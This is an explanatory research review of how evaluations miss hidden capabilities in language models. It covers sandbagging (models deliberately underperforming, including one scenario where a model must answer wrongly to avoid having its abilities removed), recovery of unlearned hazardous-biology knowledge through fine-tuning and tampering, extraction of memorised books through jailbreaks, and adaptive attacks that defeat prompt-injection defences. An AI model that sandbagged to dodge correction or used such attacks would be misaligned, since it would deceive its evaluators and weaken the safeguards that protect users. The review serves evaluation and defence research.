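Some earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues, recovered hidden capabilities by training the model not to refuse requests. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the evaluation.

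### Removing underperformance is easier than detecting it

Training on one demonstration of the right task removed the sandbagging every time, but the size of the improvement did not reliably show whether a model had been sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions although it was not sandbagging, and the 8B comparison model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

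The size of a gain also did not measure how much a sandbagging model had concealed. Oak's password raised its hacking accuracy by only 13 points, about a third of what the demonstration added. The blue team's method also favoured large gains, because it kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation itself, which selects for lucky scores in normal models as well as in sandbagging ones.

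These false alarms matter less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do. If training raises a score, the higher score is the better estimate of the danger, whatever kept the first one low. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the tasks being evaluated, without first trying to find out whether the models are sandbagging. Developers would still need to detect sandbagging to learn whether a model was deceiving them.

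The game had one blue team working against a deadline, and both sandbagging models came from the same Llama model. It shows which methods can fail, but does not give a reliable failure rate. In an earlier practice game with cruder models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms.

### Would a model with its own reasons be harder to unlock?

Training has already settled whether a password-locked model underperforms. A model that sandbagged to serve some goal might have to work out for itself when to underperform and by how much. Taylor and colleagues think this could make it easier to catch, since the plan might appear in its written reasoning. It could also make the model harder to unlock, if it adapted to the attempts. For instance, it might do well on tasks that looked like training, and so avoid being changed, but still underperform elsewhere.

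In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt call their results a moderate reason to doubt that scheming models could sandbag effectively against good countermeasures. They caution that a scheming model might need more demonstrations than a password-locked one, which has seen good answers during its training, because it might have to work out what a good answer is. However, more capable models usually learn from fewer examples, which would help the evaluator. They also caution that unlocking spread between subjects in experiments where nothing was working to prevent it, whereas a scheming model might influence what it learned from the training. They suggest testing this by letting a red team retrain the model at intervals while the evaluators try to unlock it.

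Other researchers have started giving models a reason to hide a capability instead of locking it. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K2.6 reads that models with more than ten correct answers go through a procedure to remove their capacity for sabotage. The model already has ten and must get the next question wrong to stay deployed. The test uses only questions that the model answered correctly without this story. It measures whether a model tends to underperform when it has a reason to, but not how easily training removes that tendency.

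The best method also needs good demonstrations, and these may not exist. Nobody can demonstrate a skill that no human has, and Roger and Greenblatt add that some tasks may require forms of reasoning that humans do not understand. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* raises a similar problem for models that reason in idiosyncratic English or in strings of numbers instead of words. The Llama-7B results showed that weaker demonstrations are a poor substitute.

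Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers, but it can reinforce only what the model tries. Researchers can train models to hold back during reinforcement learning, so a score that stays low throughout training does not prove that the skill is absent. If evaluators cannot judge the answers, they have to train on tasks they can check and hope the effect carries over to the tasks they cannot, an approach that led the blue team to clear Oak.

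## How much stored knowledge do ordinary questions fail to bring out?

Researchers can measure how much stored knowledge ordinary questions miss when they have something to compare the answers with. For a password-locked model, they can compare its answers with and without the password. If a model has memorised a book, they can check its output against the printed text. If developers have used unlearning to remove knowledge from a model, they can compare its scores with those from before the removal.

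### Reciting the training data

Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it word for word. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens in normal use. The researchers gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as travel blog posts and film reviews. The companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for matches in ten terabytes of web text. Depending on the model, about 7 to 15 per cent of the output lay in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online.

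Many of these strings were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches, which are better evidence of memorisation, were rare. About 2.5 per cent of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. One of the longest was 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article about black holes. When Aerni and colleagues told the models not to reproduce existing text, the overlap for Meta's Llama models fell from around 16 to around 6 per cent, but the models still occasionally produced matches of 600 to 700 characters.

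Searches aimed at memorised text find far more than ordinary questions do. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT emitted training data at 150 times its normal rate when researchers pushed it out of its usual conversational style. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few, including the first Harry Potter novel, so thoroughly that it could produce nearly the whole text from the opening words.

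Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack, but these safeguards do not always prevent the extraction of memorised text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models*. In some cases, a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced entire books almost word for word, and one book reached 95.8 per cent on the paper's measure of near-verbatim recall.

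A few opening words cannot contain a novel, so the rest of the text must have come from the weights. Judging the weights by the 1,000-character matches in normal use would greatly underestimate what some models contain, though the normal-use figures are still the better guide to what an ordinary user receives. What the weights contain and what users receive both matter in copyright disputes. Cooper and colleagues complain that each side in these disputes makes sweeping claims about memorisation that are true of only some models and books.

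### How developers try to make a model forget

The surest way to remove knowledge from a model is to train a new one without the relevant text, but this is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods alter the existing model instead. They typically use a *forget set* of text about the unwanted subject and a *retain set* of other text to help preserve the rest of the model's knowledge.

One family of methods reverses ordinary training. Training normally adjusts the weights to lower the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. *Gradient ascent* adjusts them to raise the loss on the forget set. On its own this can badly damage the whole model, so *gradient difference* also trains on the retain set in the normal way. It minimises

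−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set),

where a larger α gives the other knowledge more protection. *Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is a gentler version that makes answers from the forget set less likely than they are in a reference copy of the model.

Other methods change the model's activations. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) trains the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces something like random noise in certain layers, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. *Representation rerouting* trains the model so that the activations for unwanted text point in a direction unrelated to their original one. It is the circuit-breaking technique that made some password locks harder to remove.

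*Erasure of language memory* (ELM) trains the model to avoid words that would mark the writer as an expert on the subject.

Developers usually check the result just by asking the model questions. The standard test for hazardous biology is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote to measure knowledge related to biological weapons without asking for anything dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. Developers aim to reduce the model's score to that level without lowering its scores on general tests.

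WMDP-Bio scores can overstate or understate what a model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent, so a score well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing does not prove that a model knows any biology. A low score does not prove ignorance either. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) found that after unlearning with RMU, one model answered with a single letter from A to D only 40 per cent of the time. It got about 40 per cent of those answers right, but its overall score was only about 30 per cent because its other responses were counted as guesses.

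### Eight methods, eleven attacks

Che and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of unlearning methods, and their result for rerouting showed how badly a failed search can mislead. They applied eight methods to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, saved several versions of the model for each method as the unlearning progressed, and attacked every version in eleven ways. Five attacks searched for a prompt that would raise the WMDP-Bio score. The other six were forms of *model tampering*, which changes a model's weights or activations.

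They ranked the versions by an unlearning score:

(fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original accuracy − 0.25).

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and has lost no general ability. Rerouting lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96.

The table shows the best version of each method. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that tampering restored. It is calculated the same way as recovery in the password experiments, with the original model's accuracy of 0.70 as the target.

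| Method | Unlearning score | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Lost accuracy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% |
| RepNoise (adds noise to activations) | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% |
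| ELM | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% |
| TAR (trains against tampering) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% |
| PB&J (alters activations) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% |

The results for RMU show how much the conclusion depends on the search. The model kept about 2 per cent of its original above-chance accuracy on plain questions, 20 per cent under the best prompt attack, and 71 per cent under the best tampering attack. Tampering reversed even more of the unlearning from rerouting and ELM, the two methods with the highest unlearning scores, restoring nearly all of the lost accuracy.

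Across all eight methods, tampering raised accuracy to between 0.36 and 0.71. TAR had the lowest figure, but it also badly damaged the model, which often struggled to write fluently. The damaged model scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original. TAR's resistance to tampering is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove one subject and leave the rest intact. The damage does not fully explain this resistance, because gradient difference left a model that was just as incoherent, and tampering still raised its accuracy to 0.67.

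Che and colleagues used little fine-tuning, at most 16 update steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

Jang and colleagues tested the same eight methods with a fixed list of rewordings. They turned questions into poems or conversations, translated them, removed technical terms or put irrelevant text before them. This non-adversarial search found much less, recovering little knowledge from seven of the eight methods.

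ELM was the exception. Adding irrelevant filler text in Hindi raised one ELM model's accuracy to 57.3 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the original. In tests by Che and colleagues, five optimised prompt attacks had raised a different ELM model's accuracy to only 38 per cent. The models had different origins, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a simple, odd prompt can sometimes bring out more knowledge than a more systematic search.

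Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly, partly because the classifiers they trained to read the right answer from the model's activations found nothing useful. The tampering results suggest that the knowledge was still in the weights. If so, neither the rewordings nor the classifiers reached it. But the tampering may instead have put the knowledge back.

### Could fine-tuning have taught the answers again?

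Che and colleagues did some of their fine-tuning on biology papers, including papers from the forget set, so their models may have relearned some answers from them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that avoids this problem.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and the training data had given that date. If unlearning truly removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, if θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the correct answer, removal means that

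I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that someone could learn about Y by examining the altered weights.

Nobody can calculate how much stored knowledge ordinary questions miss in a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that don't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. They divide the facts into a set T of 628 and a set V of 157. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Since the facts in T don't reveal the answers in V, any improvement on V must come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

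They tried this with gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. The facts included historical dates, general knowledge and hazardous topics, and the unlearning could cost the model no more than 5 per cent of its accuracy on other subjects. They measured

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V) / (original model's accuracy on V),

with both models fine-tuned on T first. For knowledge from the models' original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method.

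That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it counts correct guesses, but most of the knowledge was still there even after allowing for this. On four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would score about 25 per cent. If the original model scored 70 per cent, that would be a recovery rate of 36 per cent, and a recovery rate of 88 per cent would correspond to about 81 per cent of the original model's accuracy above chance.

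Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until the model's accuracy on subjects it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25 per cent. Fine-tuning on T still brought back much of the knowledge that the unlearning was meant to remove.

The results were different for facts that the model had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names, gave each a random year of birth, taught these to a model and then applied unlearning. With RMU, the recovery rate was high again. With the other two methods it was below 35 per cent, about what one would expect from a model that did not know the birth years. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2 per cent on V after fine-tuning on T, which also confirms that T did not reveal the facts in V. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. Many unlearning studies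 use invented facts like these, so they may make the methods look better than they would on knowledge from the original training.

A low recovery rate would be more convincing if the attack reliably recovered knowledge known to be present. To test the attack, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35 per cent, and fine-tuning on T quickly raised it to 83 per cent. Still, they warn that the attack could fail if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different way, because uncovering one fact would then not help uncover the others.

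The attack can also fail because the attacker chooses poor training settings. RepNoise is meant to make fine-tuning harder. Deeb and Roger searched more widely for good settings when attacking it than they had for the other methods, and they then got as much accuracy from the RepNoise model as from the original.

### Recovery through harmless text

An attacker may not need any of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on harmless public information. For hazardous biology, they found articles related to 15 of the test questions, had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background, and made sure that none of these paragraphs directly answered a test question.

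They then asked 70 questions without showing the options and had a language model grade each answer from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after retraining on the harmless text, which is close to the grade before unlearning. These questions were harder to answer by guessing than multiple-choice ones, but the result depends on an automatic judge.

A small experiment with names suggests why this works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model began to produce "Mark" again, although the retraining data did not contain that name. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them.

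The retrained model produced the pair much more often when the link was stronger. It did so in every test when the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, in 23 per cent of tests when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. Retraining on unrelated text was much less effective. Gibberish brought the pair back 9 per cent of the time, and women's names 20 per cent. Harmless retraining should therefore work best for facts with strong ties to public information, and may miss isolated ones.

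When Hu and colleagues retrained a model that had undergone RMU, they easily restored its answers to multiple-choice questions but not its ability to complete sentences on the same subject. This may be because recognising a right answer takes less knowledge than producing one. Retraining may also have repaired the model's ability to handle the multiple-choice format, which RMU had disrupted in the model that Jang and colleagues examined.

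### High marks for forgetting

More recent tests have looked for the gap in newer methods. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model about 200 fictitious authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. A common measure, *forget quality*, compares the resulting model with one that never learned about those two. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, scored 0.999 out of a possible 1.

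They then had a second language model write prompts to extract the missing information and revise the ones that failed. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that get the unwanted result, was 74.7 per cent for SimNPO, 72.8 to 84.3 per cent for the other three methods, and 87.5 per cent for the unprotected model.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the models remembered. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. When a person checked ten answers, the judge was right about seven. In one of the three it got wrong, it gave 0.739 to the claim that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the right answer was a florist and a game developer. The paper's main example of a successful attack is the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City, and a model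 could guess that from the name.

The results lack a comparison with a model that never learned about the two authors. If the same attacks and judge gave such a model a success rate of, say, 40 per cent, much of the apparent memory would be guesswork. But some of the recovered text is too specific to be a guess. A model that had undergone NPO repeated word for word a long sentence about how one author's parents had shaped his writing.

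Fairly plain requests could bring out information that forget quality had missed, so elaborate prompts were not the main reason for the gap. Prompts in the "direct" category, which mostly just asked for a full factual answer, succeeded 80 per cent of the time against SimNPO, more than the average for all types. Forget quality is a statistical comparison, here based on 40 questions, and with so small a sample it can easily miss a real difference.

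Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) returned to hazardous biology in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, using only prompt-based attacks. They also wrote 100 *boundary questions* about safe but closely related biology, to see what else the model had lost. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a Llama 3 model.

| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
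| None (original model) | 69 | – | 100 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 38 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 29 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 36 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 48 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 26 |

OrthoGrad, a method designed to keep unlearning from interfering with other knowledge, looks about as good as RMU on plain questions. Under attack, the model treated with OrthoGrad regained most of its lost accuracy, while the one treated with RMU regained almost none. But RMU had also left the model guessing on safe biology and lowered its general knowledge score from 60 to 40 per cent. With a different base model, RMU did far less general damage, although it lowered accuracy on the boundary questions from 98 to 47 per cent. It still held up well under attack, which raised accuracy only from 32 to 36 per cent.

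These results are compatible with the success of tampering against RMU. In the tests by Che and colleagues, prompts also recovered little knowledge from RMU models, and most of the recovery came from changing the model itself. RMU may therefore protect a model that users can reach only through prompts.

The results also depended on the kind of prompt attack. Nearly all the large gains for the Llama 3 model came from an attack that used the model's gradients to choose the prompt, which requires access to the weights. Two attacks that needed only the model's answers left OrthoGrad at 25 per cent.

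Some of the lowest scores may reflect the test more than the model's knowledge. Several methods repeatedly scored 24.67 or 24.74 per cent, under different attacks and with different examples in the prompt. We would expect this pattern if the models had started giving the same letter to every question, in which case they would get the same score whether they knew all of the answers or none of them.

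Diamant and colleagues had to discard one attack because it could give the model the knowledge it was meant to bring out. The attack used a language model to write an introduction to each question, and the introductions sometimes contained the answer or a strong hint. The researchers could filter out the direct answers but not the hints. Other attacks carry the same risk, particularly those that replace words in the prompt with freely adjustable numbers.

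### Models that never learned the material

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about hazardous biology from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. In the stricter version, they deleted every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the data. In the milder version, they ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and restored those it rated harmless. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general abilities.

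Because choosing the longest option scores so well on WMDP-Bio, the researchers used two harder versions of the test. One kept only the 868 questions that other models had failed to guess from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, without ever showing it the options together.

Plain questions did not reveal the advantage of filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data. It scored slightly lower than the filtered models on the multiple-choice test and slightly higher on the other test. A developer with only these results would have had little reason to choose the far more expensive option of training a new model on filtered data.

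Fine-tuning affected the filtered models and the circuit-broken models differently. O'Brien and colleagues first trained both on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. The researchers then trained the models directly on the WMDP-Bio forget set, about 24,000 documents, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models that relied on circuit breaking or similar methods.

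This also helps settle whether Che and colleagues merely retaught their models. If thousands of steps on the forget set could not properly teach the subject to a model that had never seen it, 16 steps on at most 128 examples are unlikely to have taught most of it to Che and colleagues' models. The comparison is not exact, because the models differ in design and Che and colleagues used one that was better at answering questions. But the conclusion agrees with the results of Deeb and Roger, whose method rules out reteaching more directly.

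However, a higher score after fine-tuning does not always mean more knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on false information about hazardous biology, expecting their scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models to exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the gains in other studies may have the same cause, particularly where researchers used the full WMDP-Bio test.

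The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this until they also fine-tuned the model. None of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. Success in such a test does not show that the weights contained the knowledge, but someone planning to misuse the model might not care where the answer came from.

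The figure of 10,000 steps also comes from the team that built the defence. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of such defences, which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers could confirm resistance to several hundred at most. O'Brien and colleagues trained on more examples and for more steps than the earlier studies they reviewed, but used one learning rate throughout. RepNoise had also seemed resistant until Deeb and Roger searched more widely for training settings that worked.

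## How much does red-teaming with fixed or weak attacks miss?

Several unlearning methods looked effective until researchers tried stronger attacks on the models. Defences against hostile inputs have failed in the same way for years, first in image classifiers and then in language models.

### Spoiled gradients

An *adversarial example* is an input, usually an image, with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. To make one, an attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error (the gradient), adjusts the pixels slightly to increase the error, and repeats. A defence can stop this search by making the classifier more robust, or by spoiling the gradient so that the search fails even though the adversarial examples still exist.

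Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on disrupting the gradients that attackers use. Some put the image through a step with no usable gradient. Others altered the image at random, so that each calculation gave a different gradient. Still others ran so many calculations in a row that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

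Athalye and colleagues countered each trick fairly simply. If a step had no gradient, they ran the defence normally but calculated the gradient as if a smooth approximation had replaced that step. If the defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly. Under attack, four of the seven classified no images correctly. By contrast, a classifier trained on adversarial examples still got 47 per cent right, and the attacks did not disprove its developers' claims.

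They also listed warning signs that a search is failing because of a flaw in the search itself. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient search misses, or an attacker without access to the weights may do better than one with access. In both cases a search that should be weaker does better, which suggests that something has gone wrong with the stronger one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had passed such tests. In most cases, they reduced accuracy to that of a model with no defence.

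Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Some developers had reused an attack built for a different defence. Others had optimised a score that did not track success, so even an attack that reached the highest score could have failed. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate the design of an adaptive attack. They had chosen the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their success against all thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But it does show that developers' adaptive attacks can be too weak to find flaws that simpler attacks expose.

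### Why a fixed set of attacks wears out

Tests of language models often went back to fixed lists of known attacks, which become less useful as developers learn from them. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, states that the company has dropped two sets of tests for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Recent models pass nearly all of those tests. Astra also resisted 99.99 per cent of attacks in a test of whether users can override the developer's instructions, so that test can barely measure further progress.

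Replacing the old attacks with ones that beat the latest model distorts the results in a different way. Suppose a model and its successor each resist 90 per cent of all possible attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester collects attacks that beat the first model and tries them on both, the first will resist none of them and the successor will resist 90 per cent, although the two are equally robust.

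OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests have this problem because attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes those earlier models likely to do worse. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those tests in the same way, the difference exaggerates the improvement.

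As a precaution, OpenAI took half of the fixed prompts from an attacker model that had not contributed to Astra's training. It also ran a separate test with attackers that read each reply and changed their approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt in the budget. It did better than earlier models on this test too, which is stronger evidence of progress than the fixed tests provide.

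Secrecy can also keep a test useful for longer. Gray Swan publishes how AI models do on safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the exact questions private so that developers can't train on them. However, a fixed set of questions still can't adapt to a new defence.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the most thorough comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on language models. The researchers used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, whereas the developers of most of the defences had reported success rates near zero.

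The researchers used four kinds of search. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones.

- The gradient search works out which changes of token would make a harmful answer more likely. Such attacks are still unreliable on language models, and the researchers used this one on a single defence.
- In the reinforcement-learning search, an attacker model gets five tries per session and sees the response and score after each. Training then makes its high-scoring attempts more likely.
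- The evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, for up to 800 queries. A second model grades each attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have given the search almost nothing to steer by.
- For the human search, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. *Spotlighting* marks which parts of the text the model should trust, and *Prompt Sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With fixed attacks, success rates against them were as low as 1 per cent. The evolutionary search raised the rate to more than 95 per cent for both. The 1 per cent rate came from a model that its developers had already trained to resist prompt injection, so it was not due to Spotlighting alone.

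The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for the seven defences the researchers added to ordinary models in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle messages, travel and office work. The fixed attack is a single standard template.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, evolutionary search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
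| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

For GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, whether or not the model had a defence. A developer who relied on it could have added any of the seven, measured a success rate of zero and credited the defence. The search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases without a defence and in 47 to 81 per cent with one. (The Protect AI figures leave out some cases, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.)

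The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, succeeded 2 per cent of the time according to its developers, but the evolutionary search succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning got past StruQ and Data Sentinel, two other defences against prompt injection, in every case tested. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO, a prompt optimised to block jailbreaks, and 100 per cent against circuit breaking, used here to stop a model from giving harmful answers.

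Tests of MELON separate the effect of feedback from the effect of knowing how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same action. On a Llama model, the fixed attack succeeded 23 per cent of the time. A search with feedback but no description of MELON reached 76 per cent, and adding a description raised that to 95 per cent. Feedback therefore accounts for most of the increase, although part of that gain comes from extra attempts, since the fixed attack got one try at each case and the search got up to 800. Nasr and colleagues did not run 800 attempts without feedback for comparison.

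PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break the defences on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

They also left out one promising type of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injected instruction can't change a plan that already exists, so most of their attacks would certainly have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read untrusted text before it can decide what to do. Still, the twelve results apply to defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, and are much weaker evidence about designs that stop such text from affecting the agent's choices.

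### People against the automated search

On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. An evaluator who treated the automated search as the strongest possible attack would have judged nine scenarios secure that the humans broke.

The comparison favours people in one way, because it puts as many as several hundred competitors against a single run of the search. Individual competitors did less well than the group. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75 per cent, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search.

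Most submissions to the competition failed, and the success rate against GPT-5 with the Protect AI filter rounds to 0.0 per cent. Yet Nasr and colleagues report that competitors beat every challenge. The average success rate is also a poor guide to whether a defence helps. In the challenge that tested PromptGuard, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of the six models. The competition paid more for shorter attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting new versions, which may have affected the averages.

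### Web agents and deceptive pop-ups

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extends the comparison to agents that browse the web. The researchers copied pages from ten websites and added pop-ups that looked ordinary but led somewhere harmful. An attack counted as a *compromise* if the agent typed into a fake login form, granted a permission or requested a file before the defence raised an alarm. In the adaptive version, a language model received a description of the defence and rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's reactions as feedback.

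For agents that read both the page's elements and a screenshot, the compromise rate against a detector called SnapGuard rose from 15.9 to 80.6 per cent. Against DeAction, which checks whether each action fits the user's task, it rose only from 70.4 to 74.1 per cent.

SnapGuard scored well at first largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the page was, and the plain borders in the test screenshots triggered it. An attacker who could change the page's appearance could avoid triggering the check. DeAction had a more relevant basis for its decisions, and it kept blocking many attempts to get permissions unrelated to the user's task. But it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Its protection weakened much more for agents that saw only screenshots, whose compromise rate rose from 60.9 to 88.3 per cent.

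For most of the other defences, the adaptive search added little because the fixed pages already succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time. Several defences had cut the success rate to nearly zero for an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. A well-designed fixed test can therefore expose much of what an easy one misses. Zhang and colleagues used a small model with 8 billion weights as both the agent and the attacker, so the rates may not carry over to leading models.

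They also retrained one detector on their attack pages, which lowered the compromise rate for the first kind of agent from 87.0 per cent to zero. The retrained detector raised false alarms on 76.7 per cent of harmless pop-ups. The 87.0 per cent was measured on the fixed pages before retraining, so the zero appears to come from another fixed test, on the same pages the detector had learned from.

### When a tailored attack does worse than a fixed one

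Knowing how a defence works does not guarantee a strong attack. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defence that limits what an agent may do, based on the user's request and on records of similar tasks. The researchers reported testing it with a fixed set of attacks and with three attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. The table gives success rates in per cent on one group of tasks. For the last three rows, the researchers designed the attacks against RATION and then reused them on an agent with no defence.

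| Attack | Knows the defence | Uses feedback | No defence | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | No | No | 42.3 | 6.4 |
| Written by hand | Yes | No | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| PAIR (a model revises each attempt) | Yes | Yes | 64.5 | 12.0 |
| Evolutionary search | Yes | Yes | 42.2 | 15.7 |

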